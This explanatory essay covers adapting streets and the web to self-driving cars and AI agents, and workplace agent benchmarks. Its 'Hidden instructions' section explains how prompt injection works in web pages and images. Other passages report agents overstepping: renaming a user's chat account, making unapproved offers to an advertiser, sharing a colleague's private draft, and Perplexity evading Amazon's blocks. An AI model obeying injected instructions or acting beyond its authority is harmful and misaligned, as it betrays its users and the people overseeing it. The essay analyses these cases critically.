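The government then spent four years preparing. It ran a huge publicity campaign, and workers altered junctions, moved signs and adapted buses. The authorities kept most private traffic off the roads on the night before the change on 3 September 1967, and lowered speed limits for a time afterwards. The project cost roughly 630 million kronor.

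Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967. Only four months of 1967 came after the change, so something else may have contributed to the fall. By 1969, crash rates were back to about their previous level. The most likely explanation for the temporary improvement is that people drove more carefully while the new side felt strange, and that the lower speed limits helped.

The convention held because once everyone had switched together, nobody had a reason to go back, but its effect on safety faded within about two years. Good results from the first few months of testing a new layout or rule for self-driving cars may therefore not last.

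Sweden also had an easier task than a city adapting to robotaxis. It replaced one simple convention with its mirror image, and nearly everyone on the road could follow the new one equally well. Changing how people share narrow streets or crosswalks would involve many conventions and leave some people worse off. Sweden made the switch despite the referendum, which shows that a government can impose even an unpopular convention if it prepares well. It is much less clear that a government should do so when the benefits go mainly to the companies that asked for the change.

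### How American streets passed to cars

Pedestrians had long walked in American streets and crossed them more or less where they liked. That changed without anyone setting a date. In the 1920s, as cars killed many pedestrians, residents and the motoring lobby fought over who should have the road.

The historian Peter Norton, whom Tennant and colleagues quote, writes that most pedestrians gave way to cars out of practical necessity, "leaving aside finer matters of custom, right, or equity". The new habit then helped those who claimed pedestrians didn't belong in the street. Campaigners ridiculed people who crossed in the wrong place as "jaywalkers", and cities made jaywalking an offence. In 1925 Los Angeles passed a strict traffic ordinance that other cities used as a model.

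People first stepped aside because cars were dangerous, and lawmakers later treated stepping aside as their duty. On Norton's account, the motoring lobby had a lot to do with that second step. The British case suggests that the offence was a choice, even if heavy, fast vehicles would have driven people off the road under any law. Britain also had cars and a motoring lobby, and Mervyn O'Gorman, the Highway Code's architect and vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club, wanted more control over how pedestrians crossed. Yet the Code still forbids pedestrians from being on the road in only a few cases, such as on motorways.

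British pedestrians changed their habits too. The police blamed them for their own deaths, and one officer said in 1929 that many inquests should return a verdict of suicide. Even now, people hurry over crossings where they have the right of way, according to research that Tennant and colleagues cite. Evidently, people can come to behave as if the road belonged to cars even without a law against jaywalking.

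The American rules lasted for about a century. Since 2023, police in California have generally not been allowed to stop someone for jaywalking unless there is an immediate danger of a collision. But the wide roads and distant crossings built in the meantime remain, and they make crossing on foot slow or dangerous even when it is legal.

Self-driving cars could revive the same argument. Tennant and colleagues report that some supporters of the technology want pedestrians to behave more predictably or even carry radio tags that cars can detect. Tags might prevent some collisions, but if cars came to depend on them, someone with a flat battery or no tag would be in more danger than before. Drivers and insurers might then treat walking without a tag as careless, much as people once came to see walking in the street.

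The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission started from the assumption that everyone who can use the road now will continue to do so, and they proposed no restrictions on existing road users to make way for automated vehicles. This approach protects people from new legal restrictions, but not from a gradual change of habit like the one Norton describes.

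## Tests and disputes over AI agents on the web

A shop can keep its website for people and build a separate interface for programs more easily than a city can build separate streets for robotaxis. Many agents instead use the same pages as people, sometimes against the owner's wishes, and Amazon has sued the maker of one such agent.

### What a website assumes about its visitors

For most of the web's history, site owners could assume that a visitor was a person. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) lists what came with that assumption, which few sites ever needed to state: the visitor is one individual, browses at human speed, wants the content for personal use, and has to answer for any misconduct.

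An agent's speed matters because website owners buy only as much computing power as they expect to need. Suppose 100 people are browsing a small hotel's site, each opening two pages a minute, for a total of 200. An agent looking for the cheapest night could open 300 pages in the same minute by checking 30 dates for each of ten rooms.

Many pages are free because advertisers pay for people's attention. An agent that picks out one fact and ignores the advertisements breaks no written rule, but the owner earns nothing from the visit.

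Sites also tend to assume that each account belongs to one person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating many fake accounts to stream it.

Some sites use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, to check that a visitor is a person. The puzzles have become harder as agents have improved, and *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) points out that they now keep out some people too.

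Site owners can also use *robots.txt*, a text file, to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. The convention dates from 1994, when most such visitors were search engines' *crawlers*, programs that copy pages so that people can find them. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, but the arrangement suited both site owners and search engines because the search engines sent readers to the sites they copied.

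AI companies send back far fewer visitors. By mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every visitor it referred, according to a figure from the internet company Cloudflare that Bandara and colleagues cite. Many site owners therefore have little reason to let AI crawlers in, and the crawlers' operators have less to lose by ignoring a request to stay out.

### Do AI crawlers respect robots.txt?

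Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes a test in which ChatGPT read a website's robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers are asked not to visit, and stopped when the file disallowed crawling. When Cloudflare removed the ban but showed a page blocking access, ChatGPT stopped again. Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, of disguising its crawlers to continue. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots, so it has an interest in the result, and a test of two companies can't show how common violations are.

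TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to publishers' sites, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the result, and its customers are not a random sample of the web.

It is also debatable whether robots.txt should apply to an agent that opens a single page at its user's request. Perplexity thinks it should not, saying in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* that "user agents are exactly that: agents of the user." Lù and colleagues observe that if regulators enforced robots.txt, they would penalise agents that serve as assistive technology along with those that copy whole sites. An agent that reads one page aloud to a blind person needn't put more load on the site than she would by visiting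 it herself.

Bulk copying can be expensive for the site. In May 2024, one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes from Read the Docs, a software documentation host, and cost it over $5,000 in bandwidth. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps on servers near them, while crawlers also request obscure pages that must come from its main data centres.

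In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers unless a site's owner allows them, and introduced a way for owners to charge for each page crawled. Cloudflare handles over 16% of the world's internet traffic, according to Bandara and colleagues, so it can change the default for many sites at once, much as an authority can move everyone to a new convention. Owners no longer have to rely on crawlers' operators to respect their wishes, but a block works only on crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise.

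### Using the page as a person would

Adaptation on the web means building an agent that can work with pages as they are. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot, the page's code, or both. It then chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing in a box, and looks at the result.

A picture of the page is compact, but it leaves out whatever is inside a closed menu. The page's code usually includes the menu, but also a great deal that matters only for display. Lù and colleagues note that the code can exceed a million *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. At $2 per million tokens, an agent that reads that much at each of 20 steps costs about $40 per task.

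That is a high estimate, because most pages are shorter and developers can strip out code that the agent doesn't need. But a stripping method that works on one site often fails on another. A site's developers can also completely change the code the agent receives without changing how the site looks to a person.

Researchers test these agents on benchmarks such as WebArena, which contains working copies of a shop, a forum and other kinds of site. A program checks whether the agent has achieved the right result. At WebArena's release in 2023, the best agent tested, which used GPT-4, completed about 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. By January 2025, OpenAI's browsing agent had reached 58%. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so both agents' scores are out of date, but they show how quickly agents improved on pages that nobody had redesigned for them.

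Chan and colleagues mention misunderstanding the task and getting stuck in a loop as two typical failures. Small errors also add up over a long task, so noticing and correcting mistakes can matter as much as making fewer of them. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake completes a 20-step task 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds only 36% of the time.

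A benchmark that checks only the final result can miss conventions the agent broke along the way. An agent gets full marks for buying the right shoes even if it opened 300 pages to find them or signed its user up for marketing emails. A test on a copied website also can't show whether the agent would slow the site for other customers, because the copy has none.

### A separate entrance for programs

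Many sites already have an *application programming interface* (API), a set of commands through which one program can request data or actions from another. Lù and colleagues think existing APIs are a poor fit for agents. These APIs usually offer far fewer actions than the page does, and often can't even sort a list of products. They may also block an agent that sends too many requests in a short time.

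Newer protocols give agents a standard way to discover and use a program's functions. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents from different makers work together. Microsoft's NLWeb lets people and agents query a website in ordinary language, and every NLWeb site also works with the Model Context Protocol.

Lù and colleagues want to go further, with an *agentic web interface* designed for agents from the start. They propose six principles. The interface should follow a common standard, keep people in control, and guard against malicious agents and content. It should also give the agent only the information it needs, cost little to host, and be easy for developers to maintain. They suggest, for example, a queue for agents, so that a rush of automated requests doesn't slow the site down for people.

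They deliberately offer no prototype, because they think site owners, users and researchers should design the interface together. That makes sense for a shared standard, but it also means nobody has tested whether one interface can satisfy all six principles.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest flight from Montreal to Boston that includes a suitcase. The table shows how the booking might work under each approach.

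| Stage | Through the ordinary page | Through an agentic interface |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent closes a pop-up, finds the date boxes and fills them in | The agent sends one request with the cities, date and suitcase |
| Compare | It opens each fare to find out whether a suitcase is included | It receives a list with the total price of each fare |
| Commit | It works out which button makes the booking final | It uses a command marked as final, which needs the traveller's approval |
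| Pay | It uses the card saved in the traveller's browser | It uses a permission that covers only this booking |
| After a redesign of the page | It may have to work out the layout again | It carries on as before |

A person knows that "continue" usually leads to another page and "pay now" takes the money. The interface makes this explicit, so the agent no longer has to know the convention. But the airline decides what the interface includes, and if it leaves out the cheapest fares or offers refunds only on the web page, the agent has to go back to clicking through the page.

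*Beyond Browsing*, by Song and colleagues, tested two agents on the same WebArena tasks. The agent that could only browse completed about 15% of them, while the one that could also use the sites' APIs completed about 39%. The gain was greater on sites with extensive, well-documented APIs. Both agents used a 2024 model that was poor at browsing, so a newer model might gain less from API access.

The cost saving could last longer. If an efficient interface needed five steps and returned 2,000 tokens at each, the agent would read 10,000 tokens for the whole booking. At $2 per million tokens, that would cost two cents, compared with $40 in the expensive case above. These figures are invented, but even an interface that used 100 times as many tokens would cost only $2.

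Getting such an interface adopted is a coordination problem, because sites gain little from building one that no agent uses, and agent developers gain little from supporting one that few sites offer. The interface also becomes less necessary as agents get better at using ordinary pages. For this reason, Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that there might be limited time to encourage separate channels for agents. They suggested that sites could attract agents by allowing them more requests through the separate channel than through ordinary pages.

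### Identifying agents and undoing their mistakes

Chan and colleagues propose a wider set of redesigns that they call *agent infrastructure*, meaning systems outside an agent that shape its dealings with others. They compare these systems to traffic lights and roundabouts.

Part of this infrastructure would let people find out who is responsible for an agent. *Identity binding* verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to the agent's actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when necessary, for example in a fraud investigation. But a leak could still expose whistleblowers or anyone else with good reason to stay anonymous.

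An *agent ID* would identify a particular running copy of an agent. Thousands of people can use the same model at once, so the model's name doesn't help much when one copy causes trouble. If an agent creates several helpers and splits a harmful task among them, IDs could link their actions to that agent. An ID could also carry certificates, such as one about how the agent handles private data.

A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

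A *rollback* would cancel or reverse an agent's mistake. A company could use one to restore records that an agent had changed. On the web, a shop might let customers cancel an agent's order within an hour. Rollbacks work less well once the goods have shipped, and they can't undo a private message that someone has already read. An *oversight layer* is better suited to such cases because it pauses the agent so that a person can approve or reject an action before it happens.

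Oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if only one company adopts them. IDs have the same adoption problem as a new convention, because they are useful only if the sites that agents visit recognise them.

According to Cloudflare, ChatGPT Agent signs its requests using Web Bot Auth, a proposed open standard that lets a site check which company's agent is visiting. A signature is harder to fake than a name the agent gives, but it doesn't identify the person the agent works for. Amazon's terms of use require agents to identify themselves. Bandara and colleagues propose that an agent should also state whom it represents and its purpose. A site could then set different limits for different purposes in a file called agents.txt, instead of blocking every agent.

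Makers of AI agents have an incentive to declare them only if declaring gives better results than posing as an ordinary browser. Suppose access is worth 1 to an agent's maker, and sites admit 30% of declared agents. Sites detect 20% of disguised agents, and the maker loses 1 for each one detected. Declaring is then worth 0.3 on average, while posing is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. To make declaring the better choice, sites would have to admit more than 60% of declared agents or detect more than 35% of disguised ones. In laboratory experiments, people also cooperated less with bots that admitted to being bots.

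### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. A user logged in to her Amazon account can tell the Assistant to find and buy something there. In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as usual. The Assistant sends pictures of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

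*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written on Amazon's behalf, alleges that the dispute began in November 2024, when an earlier Perplexity product was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. This could make it hard for customers to return their purchases. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop, but by August 2025 Comet was shopping through customers' own accounts. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that bypassed the block.

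Amazon objects mainly to Comet identifying itself to websites as Google Chrome, which meant Amazon couldn't easily tell the agent from a customer. Amazon argues that it needs to know when an agent is present so it can monitor the agent, protect customers' data and stop conduct that harms customers. It also says Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and doesn't offer to add a purchase to a delivery already on its way. According to Engadget, Amazon compares Comet to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

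Perplexity takes nearly the opposite view. "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you," the company wrote, as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser*. It argues that its assistant has the user's permissions and rights, and that a shop may not discriminate against customers for their choice of AI. In court, it compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout.

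Neither comparison fits very well. A delivery app runs its own business between the restaurant and the diner, which is closer to Perplexity's earlier use of its own accounts than to Comet. The Assistant, unlike a browser that fills in an address, might decide which kettle to buy, and the customer may never see the alternatives.

The disguise is also less unusual than it sounds. Browsers identify themselves to sites with a short text called a *user-agent string*, and Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that Chrome's string also names rival browsers' software. Browser makers do this because some sites turn off features for browsers they don't recognise. Perplexity had an additional motive for Comet's string, however. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the company declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

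Both companies have money at stake. Amazon sells prominent positions in its search results, which an agent can ignore, and has demonstrated its own shopping agent. Educated Guesswork sides with users who want to control how they shop, and notes that nobody uses Comet on Amazon by accident. That is a good answer to the complaint about a worse shopping experience, but it is less convincing on security, since a customer can choose Comet without knowing the risks.

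Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept Comet out of customers' accounts while the case continued (PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026)). The judge, Maxine Chesney, found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*), so she treated the users' permission as insufficient.

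Perplexity appealed, and civil-liberties groups supported its reading of the law. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes their warning that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction. The hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission, and the court held that the person accessing Amazon's computers was the user. It said the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using agents.

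The judges limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to the facts before them, so it doesn't give agents a general right to pass as their users. They also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could pursue its own customers instead. If every site could enforce its own ban on agents, people might have to read each site's terms before sending an agent there.

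Amazon asked the full court to reconsider on 18 August (FindLaw (2026)), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The appeals court had accepted that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Disproving that would strengthen Amazon's argument that Perplexity itself was accessing the shop.

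Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. It objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it can use passwords without seeing them. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon can therefore still block agents it recognises, regardless of how the hacking law applies.

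Requiring agents to identify themselves and allowing shops to refuse them are separate policies. A law could require disclosure but forbid shops to refuse agents just for being agents. Shops could still limit the number of requests or ask the customer to confirm a purchase. Bandara and colleagues favour something close to this. Amazon would learn when an agent was present, and Perplexity would lose its best reason for hiding its agent. But Amazon also wants to be able to refuse agents, so disclosure alone wouldn't end the dispute.

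### Hidden instructions

Amazon's security argument has some merit. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone puts instructions in the page, hoping the agent will follow them.

Educated Guesswork gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to find the cheapest hotel room. A hotel's page might say that the traveller has changed her mind and wants a big suite. A person would find this odd, but an agent might obey. The hotel could also hide the instruction in a photograph, where it would look like visual noise.

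A dishonest hotel can already mislead people about its prices, but on a site that lists many hotels, the attack could also let one owner direct agents away from all the others. It can also affect accounts on other sites. When researchers at the browser company Brave had Comet summarise a Reddit page containing hidden instructions, the attack took over the user's Perplexity account and copied email from her Gmail.

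An instruction hidden in an Amazon product photo might make an agent buy something or post a fake review. Educated Guesswork doubts that this risk alone explains the lawsuit, because criminals have easier ways to steal from shoppers, such as card fraud. That could change if hidden instructions became easy to use on many shoppers at once.

A browser can reduce the damage from malicious instructions in web pages by keeping an agent's shopping separate from the user's email and bank account. This doesn't protect the user on the shopping site, because the agent has to read its pages to shop. Telling the model to ignore instructions in pages doesn't work well, and stronger defences are still incomplete.

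A special interface for agents would remove some places to hide instructions, such as invisible text in a page's layout. But the interface would still have to deliver product descriptions and customer reviews, and anyone who can write a review can put an instruction in it. A dishonest site could also mislabel a function, so that "check price" placed an order.

Lù and colleagues also warn that an agent using the internal APIs behind a site's pages with a powerful access key can skip the password prompts and two-factor checks that would stop a person. Anyone who obtains a log of agent IDs could learn which agents handle valuable accounts and which sites they visit, and plant instructions on those sites.

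On the other hand, a separate channel for agents lets a site respond to an attack without shutting out people. If most agents use the channel, the site can close it when malicious instructions start spreading from agent to agent. If agents pose as customers instead, the site may have to either let the attack continue or lock out customers too.

Some protections work with either route because they don't depend on the agent recognising the attack. A traveller could give her agent a payment card that works only for airlines, with a $300 limit. A hidden instruction might still make the agent book the wrong flight, but the agent couldn't buy a $2,000 ticket or empty her bank account.

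## Benchmarks and case studies of agents in workplaces

A shopping agent mostly deals with strangers, but an office agent joins people who have worked together for years, and much of what they expect of each other comes from that history.

### A change of beneficiary

In the Harvard Business Review article *Designing Agentic AI Systems Around Your Company's Implicit Rules*, marketing professor K. Sudhir describes a wealthy client who phoned her financial services firm to change the beneficiaries of her accounts. One AI agent classified the request correctly, the operations department processed it, and another agent sent her a standard confirmation.

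According to the extract in OODA Loop's *How to Design Agentic Systems Around the Implicit Rules*, an experienced advisor would have suspected that the client making the request was thinking of leaving, and would probably have called her. At a quarterly review three weeks earlier, she had brought up estate planning with her advisor of two years, asked how easily she could move her accounts, and mentioned a friend who had moved to another firm, but none of this was in the customer database.

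The agents lacked both the facts and the habit of calling. The firm could make up for both with a rule that the advisor hears about every change of beneficiary. This redesign would work even if no agent ever learned to recognize a hint.

Sudhir advises firms to use agent deployments as an "X-ray" that reveals their unwritten rules, and then to redesign the organisation around what they find. But some failures leave no trace. The firm's records would show a request handled quickly and correctly, and if the client left three months later, the firm might not connect the two. To find such cases, experienced staff would have to review a sample of the requests that agents had apparently completed without trouble.

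The firm could also give its agents access to records of its calls. *Era by Eon* (2026) tested 12 agents on questions about a company, including four questions whose answers depended on a remark someone had made on a call. The agents answered those four questions correctly in 54 of 144 runs. The four agents that used Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra were right in 39 of their 48 runs, and the other eight in only 15 of 96. So the best models can usually find a passing remark when a question depends on it.

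But nobody asked Sudhir's agents a question. *PRAXIS* (2026), a paper on undocumented conventions in software, describes a coding agent that confidently submitted tidy code that failed every test. Nothing the agent could see suggested that it was missing a convention, so it had no reason to look for one.

### Simulated offices

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in a simulated software company with shared files, a chat system and colleagues played by a language model. Its 175 tasks cover areas such as programming, finance and personnel. The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of them.

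Some of the failures were social. One agent had to ask a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as finished and never wrote to her. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed in the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

Scores have risen since. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50.0% of the tasks with a command line and a set of ready-made tools. With the tools alone, it completed 24.1%, at about twice the cost per task. This 25.9-point difference between interfaces is larger than the gap between the old best score and the new one, though those two scores are only roughly comparable because a different model played the colleagues.

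*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks across 60 occupations. The technical work is easy, and the difficulty lies in dealing with other people. In one task, the agent is the programming director at a television station where a network broadcast has displaced a local show. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent tested, rebuilt the schedule and told the right people. But in two of three runs, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it.

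The table shows how often agents passed different kinds of check, averaged over 11 models. The last column compares them with professionals who did some of the same simulated workdays.

| What the check tests | Number of checks | Passed by agents | Agents' lead over professionals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 238 | 92.8% | 26 |
| Dealing with others, apart from discretion and fairness | 254 | 76.3% | 21 |
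| Discretion and fairness | 74 | 61.3% | 1 |

The professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running eight times faster than real time, so the comparison favours the agents. Even so, the agents had no clear lead on discretion and fairness. Their most frequent failure there was revealing a secret through the wording of their refusal to share it.

Letting the models reason for longer led to 30% fewer failures to do something required, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability did better on most checks, but their scores barely predicted which of them would keep a confidence. A firm therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be more discreet.

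GPT-6.2 Astra's results also varied between runs. Of the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it passed 47 every time, 32 some of the time and 15 never. A firm that tried each task once could easily conclude that the model does some of those 32 reliably. These rates don't apply to office work in general, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development.

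CoworkerBench also doesn't test purely tacit conventions, because Barres and colleagues made sure, in fairness to the agents, that each expectation was discoverable somewhere in the simulated company. For example, the need for the sales manager's approval was in the advertiser's contract, which the agent had in its files. Conventions that nobody has written down are presumably even harder for agents to follow.

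### An agent in real teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Team Agent, an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The agent could read the teams' chats and shared files, report software bugs and arrange meetings, often without being asked. The researchers, who work at Google, interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

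Team Agent tagged one team's vice-president in 16 bug reports. The vice-president belonged to the team, but people there knew not to involve an executive in routine repairs. Another participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how the poster was going, the agent posted a link to the file. The agent had permission to open it, but people don't normally share someone else's draft.

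The agent also treated old notes as current. One night it filled a document with comments about contradictions that were only differences between versions, and developers lost part of the next morning dealing with them. After brainstorming sessions, one participant said, it produced "so many documents that no one has ever opened or read".

Some of the agent's actions implied promises that it could not keep. In these teams, an emoji under a request for help could mean that a colleague was dealing with it. When the agent responded to such requests, people assumed that someone was helping and stayed silent. The self-driving car that stopped beside a family at the kerb caused a similar misunderstanding, because people interpreted its action as they would a person's.

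The developers and teams made several changes:

- **A wall between private and group chats.** The developers programmed the agent to keep what people told it privately out of its group conversations. This protected confidences, but it also stopped the agent from using them tactfully. One participant pointed out that a good project manager acts on private information without repeating it.
- **Spaces without the agent.** Some people moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats that the agent couldn't read.
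- **A trial period.** One team treated the agent like a new employee and gave it low-stakes tasks inside the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes.

The agent's initiative was sometimes valuable. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document. Making the agent wait for instructions would have prevented many of the mistakes, but also some of these successes.

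Qadri and colleagues deliberately interviewed both people who had a good opinion of the agent and people who had a bad one, so the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. Some of the authors had developed the agent, but they saw only anonymised quotations and the final results.

### A shop that gave too many discounts

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the staff chat system, and the shop lost money.

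When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied that it would bear the request in mind, although the six cans cost $15 online. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that stocked it for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When someone questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, then resumed offering them within days.

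A human shopkeeper knows that customers who ask for a discount often don't expect to get one. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training to be helpful made it act more like a friend who wants to be nice. Giving in is normal between friends, so Claudius may have been following a real convention in the wrong setting.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Prices went up and customers waited longer, but quotes were more realistic, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists preserve the lessons of an organisation's earlier mistakes.

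Giving Claudius a manager was less useful. Anthropic put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge, and discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in the same phase, and the staff were also getting tired of haggling, so it's unclear from the experiment how much the procedures achieved on their own. The procedures also didn't help with situations nobody had foreseen. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, a kind of contract US law has banned since 1958. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

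### What written rules can fix

Project Vend provides reasonable evidence for writing procedures down, but the television station case shows that this may not be enough. The agent's files already contained the rule about the sales manager's approval, and the agent still broke it in two runs out of three.

Software can enforce a rule instead of relying on the agent to follow it. Claudius needed a person to buy stock because Anthropic never gave it a way to pay. The television station could likewise hold any message offering airtime until the sales manager approved it. Enforcement makes an agent more predictable but also blocks reasonable exceptions, as the separation between Team Agent's private and group chats did.

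A more flexible approach is to write down where judgement is needed. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) proposes additions to ordinary written rules, including limits on the agent's judgement, the values at stake, and questions about those values that the organisation hasn't settled. The list of unsettled questions could be especially useful because it would show an agent when to ask, but it can only include questions that someone has noticed are unsettled.

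Suppose a shop's policy is to refuse refunds after 30 days, but its staff quietly make exceptions, such as for a customer who was in hospital. If 50 of the 1,000 late requests each year deserve an exception, an agent that strictly applies the policy will refuse all 50.

Now suppose the agent can make exceptions itself. It recognises 45 of the 50 deserving cases, but also approves a fifth (190) of the other 950, so about four out of five of its refunds are mistakes. If the agent instead passes all 235 cases to staff, who spend five minutes on each, the reviews take about 20 hours a year and the 45 deserving customers still get their money.

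Passing the doubtful cases to staff is clearly the best of these options, provided the staff still know when to bend the rule. They learned that partly by handling ordinary requests, and new employees may not get the same practice once an agent handles most of those requests. The agent would also have to adapt as customers learn which stories get a refund.

### Rebuilding the organisation

Some economists expect the benefits of AI to lag behind its abilities because organisations have to change first. The economic historian Paul David made the best-known version of this argument in 1990, using electricity as his example. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout, with shafts and belts carrying power to every machine. The big gains in American manufacturing came decades later, once owners gave machines their own motors and arranged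 the machines to suit the work.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added that the change can make a firm look less productive at first, because employees spend time on retraining and new procedures. These are valuable investments, but they mostly don't count as output in the statistics.

An agent can run into the same kind of bottleneck. If it drafts a contract in a minute but the only lawyer who can approve it reviews contracts on Thursdays, the client still waits until Thursday. Barres and colleagues quote the economist Luis Garicano's remark that "the task is not the job", because a firm hires people for a bundle of tasks.

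There is some direct evidence that changing an agent's surroundings helps. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) gave agents the same eight tasks with either a company's existing materials or materials that experts had selected for the task. Agents passed more often with the selected materials (76.7% versus 68.0%) because they were more likely to find the evidence they needed. Once they found it, they did about equally well in both settings. A firm could get part of this gain by tidying its files, but probably not all of it, because the experts knew what each task would be.

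A redesign can also go out of date. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* describes a legal dispute company that wanted to modernise its contract reviews while case law and interpretations kept changing. McKinsey recommends mapping the whole process first and building in feedback from the people who use it. The advice is sensible, although McKinsey is a consultancy that earns money from such projects.

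The comparison with electricity may overstate the lag. Motors couldn't adapt to a bad factory layout, while web agents improved quickly on pages that nobody had redesigned for them. Better agents should reduce how much firms need to rebuild, but even a faster agent will have to wait for a lawyer who doesn't review contracts on Mondays.

### Agents that notice disapproval

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield wants to change both the agents and their surroundings. The agents would need *normative competence*, the ability to find out what a community treats as acceptable and to act on it. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute defines a competent agent more technically, as one that detects social sanctions, works out which behaviour caused them, and adjusts what it does next.

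The idea builds on a theory by Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. They argue that a group's norms last only if ordinary members are willing to punish violations and all punish the same things, so members need a shared way of classifying behaviour as acceptable or not. Punishment here includes mild responses such as criticism, mockery or refusing to cooperate.

In a small group, people can learn unwritten conventions from what others do and how they react. As a group grows larger and more varied, its members disagree more often and need a recognised body, such as a court, to settle their disagreements. People will act on its decisions only if those decisions are clear, stable, general and impartial enough to predict.

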